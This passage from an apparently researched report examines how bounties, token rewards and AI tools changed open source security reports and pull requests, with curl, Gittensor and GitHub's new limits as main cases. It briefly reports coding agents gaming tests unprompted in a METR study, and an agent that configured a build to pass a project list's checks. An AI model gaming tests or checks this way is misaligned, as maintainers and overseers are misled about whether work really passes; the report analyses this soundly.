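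Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were just badly written. METR didn't check how many of the agents had gamed the tests, so the gap measures how much the tests miss, not how often the agents cheated. The gap may be smaller today, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

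If a network had paid for each of these patches that passed its project's tests, it would therefore have paid for about twice as many as the maintainers wanted.

### An experiment with real payments

None of these studies appears to have paid agents or their operators based on results, or let them open extra accounts. They show that agents can game tests without being asked to, but they don't show how token rewards change how people use agents. A reward could make operators more careful because a rejection costs them money, or it could lead them to submit more work and check less of it.

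An experiment could measure this with new issues in private copies of real projects, so that no solutions existed online. Researchers would recruit people who already use coding agents and randomly assign each person to one of three payment rules: a flat fee, a payment for each pull request that passes the visible tests, or a payment for each one that a maintainer accepts. Paid maintainers would review the work without knowing which rule applied, and researchers would also run hidden tests on it.

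The test would have to pay people, because telling an agent that it will earn $100 only tests its response to that sentence. A person who will receive $100 chooses the model, writes the instructions, and decides how often to rerun the agent and whether to read the code. Records of the instructions and the agent's work would show whether the person asked for a shortcut or the agent took one unprompted. The main results would be the share of passing submissions that failed the hidden tests and the review time for each useful change.

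The researchers could study sybil submissions by limiting each account to five pull requests and selling extra accounts at random prices. If careless pull requests earned $4 each on average, an extra account would be worth $20. People who cared only about money should buy accounts at $5 but not at $40. If participants bought few even at $5, identity checks would matter less than the theory suggests.

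Such an experiment would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in gaming from 10% to 15%, researchers would need about 680 submissions under each payment rule. They would need more if each person sent several, because one person's submissions tend to be similar. At half an hour per review and $60 an hour, reviewing 680 submissions would cost about $20,000.

Gittensor could run a cheaper version, since its software now allows different reward settings for each project. It could change the settings at random times and have independent reviewers grade a sample of the merged code. With only about ten projects on its list, it would have to switch each project's settings back and forth several times to separate the effect of the reward from differences between projects.

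## Bug bounties before and after the money was withdrawn

Nobody has run that experiment, but curl, the data-transfer tool, came close to part of it when it stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. It still accepted reports, which makes it possible to compare what people sent with and without a reward. The comparison is imperfect because curl also changed the website that receives its reports, and the AI tools people use to find bugs improved a great deal in the same few months.

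curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, according to its founder and lead developer, Stenberg, in *The pressure*. A serious flaw could affect almost everyone, so security reports take priority over the maintainers' other work.

### Almost seven years of paying for flaws

curl's bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne. Awards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) notes in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. By the time the bounty ended, curl had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and researchers had received over $100,000, or about $1,150 per flaw.

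People always sent some worthless reports. Around the start of 2024, Stenberg counted 415 reports to date. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and 274 described neither. The bad ones were usually easy to spot until language models made them look convincing. In May 2025, somebody reported a new attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included fake output from a debugging tool. The report centred on a function that didn't exist. Brockmeier quotes Stenberg as admitting that he wasted "far too much time" on it.

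In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers went from reviewing about seven reports for each real flaw to more than 20. According to the website CoClaw, Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that a report typically occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Each real flaw therefore took 10 to 80 hours of review at the old rate and at least 30 to 240 hours at the new one. At $60 an hour, even 30 hours of review costs $1,800, more than the average reward.

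curl tried milder measures first. It added a question about AI use to its submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Reporters whom curl banned could come back the next day with a new account.

### What people sent once curl stopped paying

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering a reward.

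| Period | Reward | Where most reports went | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10,000 | HackerOne | Under 2 a week | About 15% |
| 2025 | Up to $10,000 | HackerOne | 3 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | None | GitHub | Far fewer | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | None | HackerOne | About 7 a week | 15% to 16% |
| Mid-October 2026 | None | HackerOne | About 10 a day | No figure |
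| One week in November 2026 | None | GitHub, in public | 8 | None |

The weekly rate for 2024 follows from Stenberg's comparisons with later years. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) gives the 2025 rate, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the confirmed share for spring 2026. The autumn figures come from Stenberg's weekly emails of 24 October and 21 November 2026.

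By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. In July, curl accepted none except from customers with paid support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) told everyone else that an emergency would have to wait until August. Reports picked up again after a quiet August. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people can help. In an email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg still describes "quite a large amount" of reports, though they are harder to count now that most go straight to GitHub.

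Real flaws increased even more than reports did. In 2025, three or four reports a week with fewer than 5% confirmed meant one real flaw every five or six weeks at best. In the spring of 2026, seven reports a week with 15% confirmed meant about one a week. A forecast from May 2026 had curl publishing 55 vulnerabilities that year. According to Stenberg, it had published 45 by mid-September, published 24 more in October, and has 19 ready for its release on 9 December. That will bring the total for 2026 to 88, one more than the bounty program confirmed in almost seven years, although some of the earliest may have been reported while curl still paid bounties.

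### Whether the money caused the flood

Stenberg suspected that money was a major cause of the junk reports in 2025. But in HackerOne's figures, report numbers were flat or falling slightly for other open source programmes with bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. The Internet Bug Bounty fund paid for flaws in both curl and Node.js, so the offer of a reward can't by itself explain the difference. curl's fame, combined with the bounty, may have attracted more people, but Stenberg left the question open.

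The drop in reports in February is weak evidence that the money mattered. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month he wrote, without giving a count, that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". He wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible, since some reporters might not have found the new address yet. At the 2025 rate, curl would have received about 14 reports in February, and chance alone could have produced anything from about 7 to 22.

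The period from March onwards is much more informative. curl still paid nothing, yet reports arrived at twice the 2025 rate, so a project can receive many reports without paying a bounty. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in security reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. In April, Stenberg asked other developers on social media whether they had seen the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said they had. One of those projects was Ruby, whose numbers had been flat the year before. The poll was informal, and people receiving many reports were probably the most likely to answer, but the responses make it harder to believe that curl's increase was due to something specific to its bounty.

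The reports most likely improved because AI models got better. When somebody asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He had read the reports from before and after the improvement, though reporters rarely told him which tools they had used.

The simple calculation of a sender's profit predicts that the share of valid reports should fall when a programme cuts its reward, because careful contributors give up first. At curl, the share roughly tripled after the bounty ended. Better tools raised everyone's chance of being right at about the same time, so the increase doesn't refute the prediction, but it does suggest that the tools had a much larger effect than the reward. Ending the bounty may also have driven away some of the people who reported invented flaws, but curl's figures don't separate that effect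 from the effect of better tools.

### Credit as a reward

People who report flaws without pay may still benefit. A confirmed vulnerability normally receives a CVE (an identifier in a public catalogue) and an advisory that thanks whoever found it. Stenberg wrote in 2022 that finding a flaw in curl might count as a "feather in the hat" for a security researcher. A commenter on Brockmeier's article similarly argued that for a mediocre computer science student who wants a well-paid job, a GitHub profile full of AI-assisted contributions could be worth far more than the AI costs.

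Companies, too, gain publicity from finding bugs, and neither Aisle, a security firm, nor Anthropic needed a $500 bounty to look for them in curl. In early September, most of the reports in curl's queue came from Aisle. Stenberg's email of 5 September 2026 links to a post on Aisle's website about finding six vulnerabilities in curl after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. Anthropic then found the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023, as Stenberg reported on 14 November 2026.

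Even a symbolic reward can attract more reports than one person can check. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thanks readers for finding errors in his books with certificates from an imaginary bank, has temporarily stopped accepting reports. According to Newsroom America, he stopped because readers were using language models to produce reports faster than he could check them.

Reporters can be tempted to exaggerate for credit as well as money, because a vulnerability earns a CVE and an ordinary bug doesn't. While the bounty was running, Stenberg complained of reporters who tried hard to present whatever they had found as a critical flaw but rarely helped to fix it. He saw the same tendency months after the bounty ended, writing in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Exaggerating a real bug to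 gain credit is a mild form of contribution gaming.

curl can't withdraw credit as easily as it withdrew the money. The team discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, another organisation can issue one. What curl can do is decide that more of the far-fetched cases are ordinary bugs, and it has begun to.

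The people who receive the reports are mostly guessing at these motives. Some reporters may just want to help, especially now that AI makes it easy.

### False reports and real ones

Maintainers complain of "AI reports" both when the reports are false and when they are valid. A false report describes a flaw that isn't there. It wastes the reviewer's time and earns its sender money or credit only if the reviewer makes a mistake. Maintainers can reject false reports through better checks, such as requiring a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem. Sending a valid report isn't gaming, even if an AI tool found the flaw in minutes, because a bounty pays for reports of flaws that need fixing. But the queue still grows if valid reports arrive faster than the maintainers can deal with them.

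curl moved from the first situation to the second within a few months. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg writes that false reports have been "practically gone" since the spring. All the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, judging by their language and length, and many came with good reproducers. This doesn't mean that agents were acting alone. Some reports came from companies running their own scanners, and others from people who had pasted in an AI tool's text.

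A batch that curl asked for shows how little a filter would now help. Anthropic offers a service called OSS-Scanner that searches important open source projects for vulnerabilities. curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
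| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Four of the 45 reports were false, so a perfect filter against false reports would have removed only those four. The last of the four had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The other 41 all described real problems, eleven of which were still unfixed on 18 November. By 5 December the maintainers had 25 more findings, and that day they put them all off until after the next release.

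The share of reports that identified a real problem also rose, from 34% of the 415 that curl had received by early 2024 to nearly 60% earlier in 2026. The later figure includes about 43% that described ordinary bugs and about 15% that described vulnerabilities.

Some reported bugs are real but unimportant. Stenberg describes AI tools that try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, although no real program would use curl that way. Such bugs have usually never caused a user problems. Each report still takes hours or days to assess, and according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, October 2026), better reports take longer because the maintainers can't dismiss them quickly.

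The same slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to assess, not including the cost of any fixes.

### Why other programmes stopped or cut back

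The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne (2026) blamed too many real findings. It said AI had made discovery broader and faster, and the balance between findings and projects' ability to fix them had "substantively shifted".

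This reason is plausible because of how the fund worked. It paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published a flaw, so a false report could waste a maintainer's time but was unlikely to earn anything. The finder received 80% of each award and the project 20%, or $200 of a $1,000 award. At curl's 2025 rates, that $200 would have had to cover at least 30 hours of review, which is less than $7 an hour, with nothing left for the repair.

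The fund had also paid curl's bounties for many years. If curl hadn't ended its programme in January, it would have needed another source of money eight weeks later.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, was in that position. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project has no budget of its own for rewards, and doesn't cite bad reports as a reason for the pause. Node.js lost the money but still accepts reports through HackerOne under the same disclosure policy, which makes it a better natural experiment than curl. HackerOne could compare the number and quality of Node.js reports before and after March with those for projects that kept paying, though it would have to allow for improvements in AI tools over the same period.

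In March, the team that runs Google's bounty for open source software began to demand stronger proof and restricted AI-generated submissions. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) explains that many reports contained invented details about how to trigger a flaw, or described bugs with little effect on security. On 1 October, Google suspended most of the programme, which had offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google still accepts reports about attacks on the software supply chain and expects to give an update on its redesign of the programme in early 2027.

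The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for a similar reason, a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, stayed open, but its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings.

These accounts suggest that money still attracts false reports. Bugcrowd's surge came in the same month that reports to curl improved, when curl no longer paid for them. In October, Google suspended its bounty over invalid reports, while Stenberg wrote that invalid reports to curl had practically disappeared.

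But programmes may define "invalid" differently. About 85% of the reports that curl received in the spring weren't vulnerabilities either, and a company that counted every ordinary bug as invalid could have described them much as Google did. Roughly a quarter of the 46,947 submissions across HackerOne in March were valid and exploitable, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. That is a higher share than at curl. A fair test would have the same reviewers grade reports from paid and unpaid programmes by the same standard.

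### Redesigned bounties

Some programmes have kept paying but changed whom or what they pay for. On 27 July, GitHub cut the rewards in its public programme by at least half. A critical flaw that used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more now earns $10,000, though researchers in an invitation-only group can earn $30,000 or more. "You don't earn more by submitting more," GitHub said in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

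GitHub lowers the bounty for researchers it doesn't know but keeps it high for those with a record of good work, who have less reason to leave than they would after a general cut. Skilled newcomers also get the lower bounty, at least until GitHub notices their work.

Since June, Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, and anyone who reaches the limit reportedly has to wait 30 days before filing another. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that researchers can ask for a higher limit. A quota suits a company that receives too many reports from both accurate and careless researchers, because it slows down both groups.

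Google also cut standard rewards for Chrome and raised the top reward for Android to $1.5 million. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's new preference for concise reports "containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". This spares reviewers the long explanations that annoy Stenberg, and a reproducer is quick to test. But a reproducer is a weaker barrier than it used to be. Stenberg notes that writing one was once a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two".

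Another approach is to pay for repairs, which makes sense if flaws are easy to find but slow to fix. Google now gives extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. When Google suspended the open source bounty, it pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to the security of open source code. HackerOne is also looking for incentives that lead to lasting repairs.

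Paying outsiders for fixes could recreate the trouble that token networks caused at sbt, because somebody has to review each patch. Several of Anthropic's findings came with a patch, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. curl does have an advantage with code, because about 200 automated jobs test every pull request before a person needs to look at it. In January, Stenberg credited these tests with keeping bad pull requests from becoming a problem. By October he was reporting a steep rise in AI-assisted ones, some from people who didn't seem to understand their own changes, and curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests.

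The new contributors have also been useful. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and volunteers were fixing many of the newly public bugs.

Money can also go to reviewers. Companies that buy a support contract from curl help pay for full-time maintainers, and in return they could still report flaws in July. This doesn't reward anyone for sending more reports, but it depends on companies choosing to pay for software they can use for free. Stenberg expects little to change in that respect.

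### Why curl rejected an entry fee

People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. When Stenberg ended the bounty, he objected that taking payments from all over the world is complicated, that refunds and disputed charges would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He thought dropping the reward was better, though he didn't rule out a fee later.

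The fee would also be hard to set. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the flaw was real. The sender would gain $10 if right and lose $10 if wrong, so reporting would pay only for people who were right more than half the time. If 15% of reports were right, as in spring 2026, senders would lose an average of $7 per report. That would stop most reports, including those from good researchers who were right one time in three.

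The same $10 fee would have had very little effect under curl's old rewards. A sender with a 5% chance of earning $500 would gain $25 on average, so a $10 fee would still leave an average profit of $15. The fee would have had to reach $25 to remove that profit, and it would have had to be much higher for anyone who hoped to earn $10,000.

Now that curl pays nothing, a fee would fall hardest on volunteers. A security company that wants publicity could afford $10 a report, but a student in a poor country might not be able to. A refundable deposit would be fairer to people whose reports are accurate, but curl would still have to take payments and settle disputes. It also wouldn't reduce the number of accurate reports, since their senders would get their money back.

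### The case for keeping bounties

curl's bounty worked as intended for its first five years. Stenberg credits it with attracting skilled researchers and making curl better, and $1,150 is a modest price for a confirmed flaw in software that runs on billions of devices. Ending the bounty saved the reward money, but the maintainers had more reviewing to do in 2026 than ever.

In his slides, Stenberg describes bounties as a way to persuade people to spend time and effort finding flaws. That reason for paying is now weaker for flaws that an AI tool can find for a few dollars, since several people will probably find them anyway. It still applies to flaws that take an expert weeks of work, and veteran researchers did respond when Google raised its rewards. Google's spending fits this pattern. It offers up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome, and SecurityWeek reports that Google expects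 its total rewards in 2026 to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million, even though some individual payments have fallen.

Stenberg predicted in January that the best reporters would keep telling curl about flaws without being paid. The serious flaw that Anthropic found supports his prediction. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, October 2026) announced it along with 21 lesser ones, and curl brought its release forward to fix it. But Anthropic had its own models and its own reasons to look, and curl is one of the best-known targets in the world. A small, little-known library offers much less publicity, so it may get neither free scans from AI companies nor much attention from experts unless somebody pays for them.

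## Identity checks, deposits and contribution policies

sbt's maintainer couldn't change what Gittensor paid for, and could only choose which strangers' code to read. Many projects are in a similar position and have tried to ration what free accounts and AI tools have made plentiful. Some limit identities, so that one person can't easily pose as many. Others limit the right to submit, or save reviewers' attention by rejecting work before anyone reads it closely. All of this also burdens honest newcomers, who at first look much like careless strangers.

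Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular GitHub projects, and identified ten countermeasures against low-quality work. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review, banning people, and refusing submissions from autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues leave open whether these measures reduce bad work without discouraging good contributors. Baltes and colleagues urge projects to measure review effort and defects before and after they adopt new rules, but few such figures exist so far.

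### Account age and shared accounts

Gittensor gives a score of zero to pull requests from GitHub accounts less than 180 days old. These accounts can still open pull requests but won't be paid for them, so the rule reduces the load on maintainers only if senders know about it and care about the money. Someone who joins GitHub to contribute has to wait six months or work unpaid.

An age rule makes extra identities more expensive but doesn't prevent them, because a person who doesn't want to wait can buy an older account. The seller hands over the login details, the account keeps its age and history, and GitHub can't easily tell that somebody else is using it. Some sellers already control many accounts that look real, as shown by the trade in fake GitHub stars, where buyers pay extra for stars from such accounts.

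Gittensor also gives a zero score to miners who share a GitHub account. This stops one person from registering five miners with one account and collecting five rewards for the same merges. Someone with five GitHub accounts would pass this check, but the age rule would make them wait until the accounts were old enough or buy older ones. Gittensor's README doesn't list how many miners either rule has caught.

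### Reputation and vouching

A reputation check examines an account's past activity. In the Transformers project, run by the AI company Hugging Face, a bot flags pull requests from new accounts and from accounts that have copied an unusually large number of projects in one day. Across the projects Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers flagged or closed 82 pull requests citing the author's profile as a reason.

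A GitHub profile is quick to check, but many reviewers don't find it convincing. Rahman and colleagues asked what would make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. Only 23.4% of respondents rated an active profile as highly or extremely influential, and 21.3% said the same of a stated wish to keep contributing. They gave more weight to what the person did during the review, such as showing test results. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) offers a reason: a well-known contributor may have had an agent write most of a change, while a stranger may have checked an agent's work carefully.

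People can also build a reputation in order to exploit it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* quotes developers who had noticed people farming contributions for their résumés, and one who warned that attackers were building realistic profiles. A score that counts merges makes such profiles more valuable. Such a score would also have rated zk0x's agent highly, because its operator had directed it to projects that readily accepted its work.

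Under a vouching system, someone the project already trusts must approve a newcomer. Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the Ghostty terminal program, released a tool for this called Vouch. According to Willison (2026), people without a voucher can't contribute, and contributors can vouch for or denounce someone in a comment. A newcomer therefore has to get to know somebody on the project before sending code, which is harder for people who are shy or don't write English well.

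Ghostty also promises in its policy to put people who send bad AI work on a public list that other projects can use. A beginner's early mistakes could then count against them elsewhere. Someone acting in bad faith, however, can start again under another name, which is why curl's maintainer, in *Death by a thousand slops*, called banning new users a "rather toothless threat".

Projects could also accept one another's vouchers, which *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) calls a web of trust. Good contributors wouldn't have to prove themselves repeatedly, but careless projects would weaken the system for everyone. HELPDESK.AI accepted most of what zk0x's agent sent, and if its approval had counted at sbt, the agent could have entered there too. Each project could reduce this risk by choosing whose vouchers to accept. GitHub points to similar earlier systems, including Advogato's trust metric and the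 Linux kernel's chain of sign-offs, but describes Vouch as experimental.

### One person with many agents

Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person. The strongest versions compare a scan of the user's face or iris with the scans of everyone already enrolled. Others rely on signs of activity, such as Human Passport's *GitHub Stamp*, which counts the days on which an account made public commits (saved changes to code) over the past three years. The check is free and takes about two minutes, but it ignores work in private projects, and a script could make a trivial commit every day.

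Even a perfect identity check would establish only who holds the account. One verified person can run fifty agents and submit all their work under one name, so proof of personhood does little to prevent a flood of submissions unless their number is also limited. If each person could have two pull requests open per project, the fifty agents together could have only two open at sbt, but about 8,000 across the roughly 4,000 projects that Gittensor once listed.

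A verified person can also rent out an account. If an extra account earns a farmer $20 a month from careless submissions and someone will lend theirs for $10, both gain. The check still raises the farmer's costs, because every account requires finding a real person. The tea protocol's checks eliminated nearly all of its wallets, which is good evidence that such checks remove fake identities, but not that the remaining people did useful work.

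Honest newcomers have to give up some privacy to pass these checks. Open source projects have long accepted code from people who use pseudonyms, and some of those people would stop contributing if they had to submit a face scan to fix a bug.

### Archestra's path to an entry gate

Archestra, whose bounties attracted a lot of untested code, tried several of these defences in turn. Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*, writes that the trouble began with a $900 bounty for adding a feature called MCP Apps to the company's open source AI platform. At first, developers asked questions, proposed plans and submitted attempts. AI accounts then filled the discussion with empty "implementation plans", and some attacked the maintainers. The discussion eventually reached 253 comments.

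Each comment sent a notification to every team member watching the project, so messages from people doing real work got lost. The spam then spread to the rest of the project. A separate issue, which asked for support for x.ai's models, drew 27 mostly untested pull requests.

Archestra's first response was London-Cat, a bot that calculated each contributor's reputation from merged pull requests and a few other signals. The bot helped the team tell contributors apart, but it didn't stop the spam, because a score doesn't prevent anyone from posting. The team then built an "AI sheriff" that could close pull requests, but it closed a few legitimate ones.

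Archestra considered ending its bounties, but in April 2026 it instead began requiring newcomers to register on its website before they can open an issue, send a pull request or leave a comment. The five-step registration includes rules about using AI responsibly and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software).

GitHub had no simple way to admit only people on an approved list, so Archestra adapted a setting that blocks everyone except earlier contributors. GitHub identifies contributors by the author named on each commit, and Git lets one person name another as the author. When somebody registers, an automated job adds their name to a file and names them as the author of that commit, so GitHub treats them as an earlier contributor.

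The gate stops agents that can't register, but a person can register and then let an agent use the account. Some agents may not need a person's help. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for AI systems, reports in Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* that at least one agent signed up for a website and configured a software build to pass the list's checks.

Archestra's workaround also gives strangers credit for a commit they didn't write, which makes commit history a slightly worse measure of experience elsewhere. Iskhakov calls the gate a "nuclear option" for a startup whose backers look at its GitHub activity. The post announced the gate, so it has no figures on whether the spam fell or how many real contributors gave up during registration.

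### Deposits for code

In theory, a refundable deposit deters careless senders at little cost to careful ones. Hackathon prototypes apply the idea to code, but no well-known project appears to require a deposit. Sats-Stamp, described by the developer conference bitcoin++, would ask unknown contributors for a small amount of Bitcoin before their pull requests enter the review queue. They would get the money back unless the submission was clearly spam.

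If maintainers keep deposits only for clear spam, beginners don't lose money for honest mistakes, but the deposit has to be larger to have the same effect. In the earlier example, a deposit of $4.21 removed a careless sender's profit if the sender lost it after every rejection. If maintainers kept it after only half of the rejections, it would have to be $8.42.

bitcoin++'s *SatGate* describes a second prototype, in which contributors pay a deposit to claim an issue. They get it back when the project merges their work and lose it if they abandon the task. This discourages people from claiming dozens of issues they never finish. But a contributor could do everything promised and still wait months for a refund if no maintainer had time to review the code.

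Both schemes require newcomers to own some Bitcoin and trust the maintainers with it. Maintainers who keep forfeited deposits would profit from rejecting people, so a project might do better to donate the money to charity. curl's objections to a fee for bug reports, including the work of handling payments and disputes, apply here too. Gittensor's collateral consists of points, so it avoids those payments.

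### Limits on open pull requests

Maintainers can limit open pull requests without asking contributors for money or identity documents. According to GitHub (2026), they have been able since 17 June to limit how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the project directly) can have open in a project. People at the limit must close one or get it merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards the limit of the person using it.

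The effect of limiting each user's open pull requests depends on the number chosen. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told other members of the mapping project GRASS that the limit could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Choinière had set it to 20, to stop one account from flooding the project without bothering regular contributors. Another member suggested two or three, so that people would think harder about what belongs in GRASS.

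GitHub's evidence that limits help consists of comments from maintainers in its post about the feature. A maintainer of AutoGPT says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. A maintainer of Homebrew describes enthusiastic people who sent many changes that each needed nearly the same review. The benefits are believable, but GitHub chose the comments and published no figures for review time or the share of good submissions.

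Limits would probably stop only a minority of slop. The 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had opened just one. The Python library click received 291 of them from 256 accounts, so even a limit of one per account could have blocked at most 35, or 12%. The same calculation for all 76 projects gives about 32%. The true figures would be lower, because projects closed half of the rejected pull requests within about six hours, so one account's submissions often wouldn't have been open at the same time.

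A limit therefore helps most against a few very active people, and less against many people who each send one bad change. Sybil accounts, where one person runs several accounts, would look like many people, and the data can't show how many of the 1,074 accounts belonged to the same people.

Senders also learn to space out their submissions. *Speedrunning Open Source* describes a system that found open issues and generated fixes. Its developer used it to send 22 pull requests in one session, and a maintainer closed three of them, in click and two related projects, within 21 seconds. The developer then changed the system to send each organisation one pull request at a time. This spared those maintainers a burst of work but did not reduce the number of organisations the developer could contact.

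GitHub acknowledges that a limit within one project doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

### What GitHub shipped in 2026

GitHub added several other controls during the year. The table shows when they became available and how they affect a newcomer.

| Date in 2026 | Control | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
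| 13 February | Turn pull requests off, or restrict them to people with write access | Can't send code |
| 9 April | Show contributors' roles in the list of pull requests | Reviewers can see the person's role before opening the change |
| 17 June | Limit open pull requests | Has to wait after reaching the limit |
| 29 June | Restrict new issues to people with write access | Can't report a bug as an issue |
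| 6 August | Set a pull request limit for a whole organisation | Faces a limit in all of its projects |

GitHub (2026) presents the February control as a way to manage quality during critical phases of development. The role labels (GitHub, 2026) save a reviewer a click but don't block anything. The June control on issues (GitHub, 2026) closes a gap, since people who can't open a pull request may post their AI tool's output as an issue instead. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes the August update as a way to spare maintainers from configuring projects one at a time. None of these announcements includes data on the changes' effects.

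In June, GitHub also said it would soon let maintainers archive low-quality pull requests, which hides them from the main list. It planned to exempt some people from limits automatically, based on signals such as account age or an earlier merge in the same project. An earlier merge is the better signal, because a maintainer has at least looked at the person's work. An exemption based on account age would give people another reason to buy old accounts.

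### Asking before coding

Some projects ask contributors to get agreement before they write anything. The documentation tool Docusaurus, for example, requires discussion and approval before significant changes. This can spare both sides wasted work, and a short conversation may show whether the person understands the problem. But a newcomer who could fix a bug in an hour may have to wait a week for permission.

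GitHub has considered letting projects require that every pull request link to an issue. That rule alone would filter out few slop pull requests, since 66.6% of those in the study by Raskin and colleagues already linked to an issue, and the rest could have complied by opening one first. One mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* had seen someone open a nonsensical AI-generated issue and then submit an AI-generated fix that deleted large blocks of code.

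Assigning each issue to one person is stricter and prevents cases like Archestra's, where one feature drew 27 attempts. However, asking for an assignment takes only a comment, so maintainers can end up flooded with requests for work instead of pull requests. Many of the comments on Archestra's bounty were proposals of this sort, and RustChain had the same problem with bounty claims. Another mentor in the same study said their project had stopped assigning issues altogether.

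At least one project in Hora and colleagues' data has banned AI on issues that are labeled easy and come with instructions. Maintainers often set such issues aside so that beginners can learn, but an agent can finish one before a beginner has read the instructions. The ban is hard to enforce, but it makes clear that these issues are meant for beginners.

### Projects that closed to outside code

tldraw, a drawing tool, went further in January 2026 and began to close all pull requests from outsiders automatically. Its founder explains the decision in an essay. The pull requests had looked good and passed their tests, and the team had begun merging some of them, according to Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*. Then Ruiz noticed that their authors nearly always ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes without signing the required agreement, and had opened dozens of pull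 requests in other projects.

Some of the bad fixes began with Ruiz's own AI tool. Ruiz used it to turn hasty notes into detailed bug reports, and when a note was too vague, the tool sometimes invented a problem. Outsiders' AI tools then wrote code to fix it. Previously, nobody would have written a long fix for an obviously rough note, but now the reports looked professional and fixes took little effort. A person needed to decide whether the report made sense, and Ruiz argues that an outsider couldn't have done so.

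Ruiz argues more broadly that writing code was never the most valuable part of a contribution. Years earlier, Ruiz had added new arrowheads to another drawing program, Excalidraw. The hard part was agreeing with the maintainers on how users would choose an arrowhead, and writing the code was almost a formality. In Ruiz's view, if AI can write the code, the maintainers may as well do that step themselves. Ruiz concludes that when good and bad work look alike, outside code is probably worth "less than zero".

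This argument is strongest for a company with paid staff who know what they want to build. At sbt, a volunteer had left issues untouched for years, and miners fixed some of them. The volunteer could have run an agent instead, but would still have needed time to choose the issues, direct the agent and check its work.

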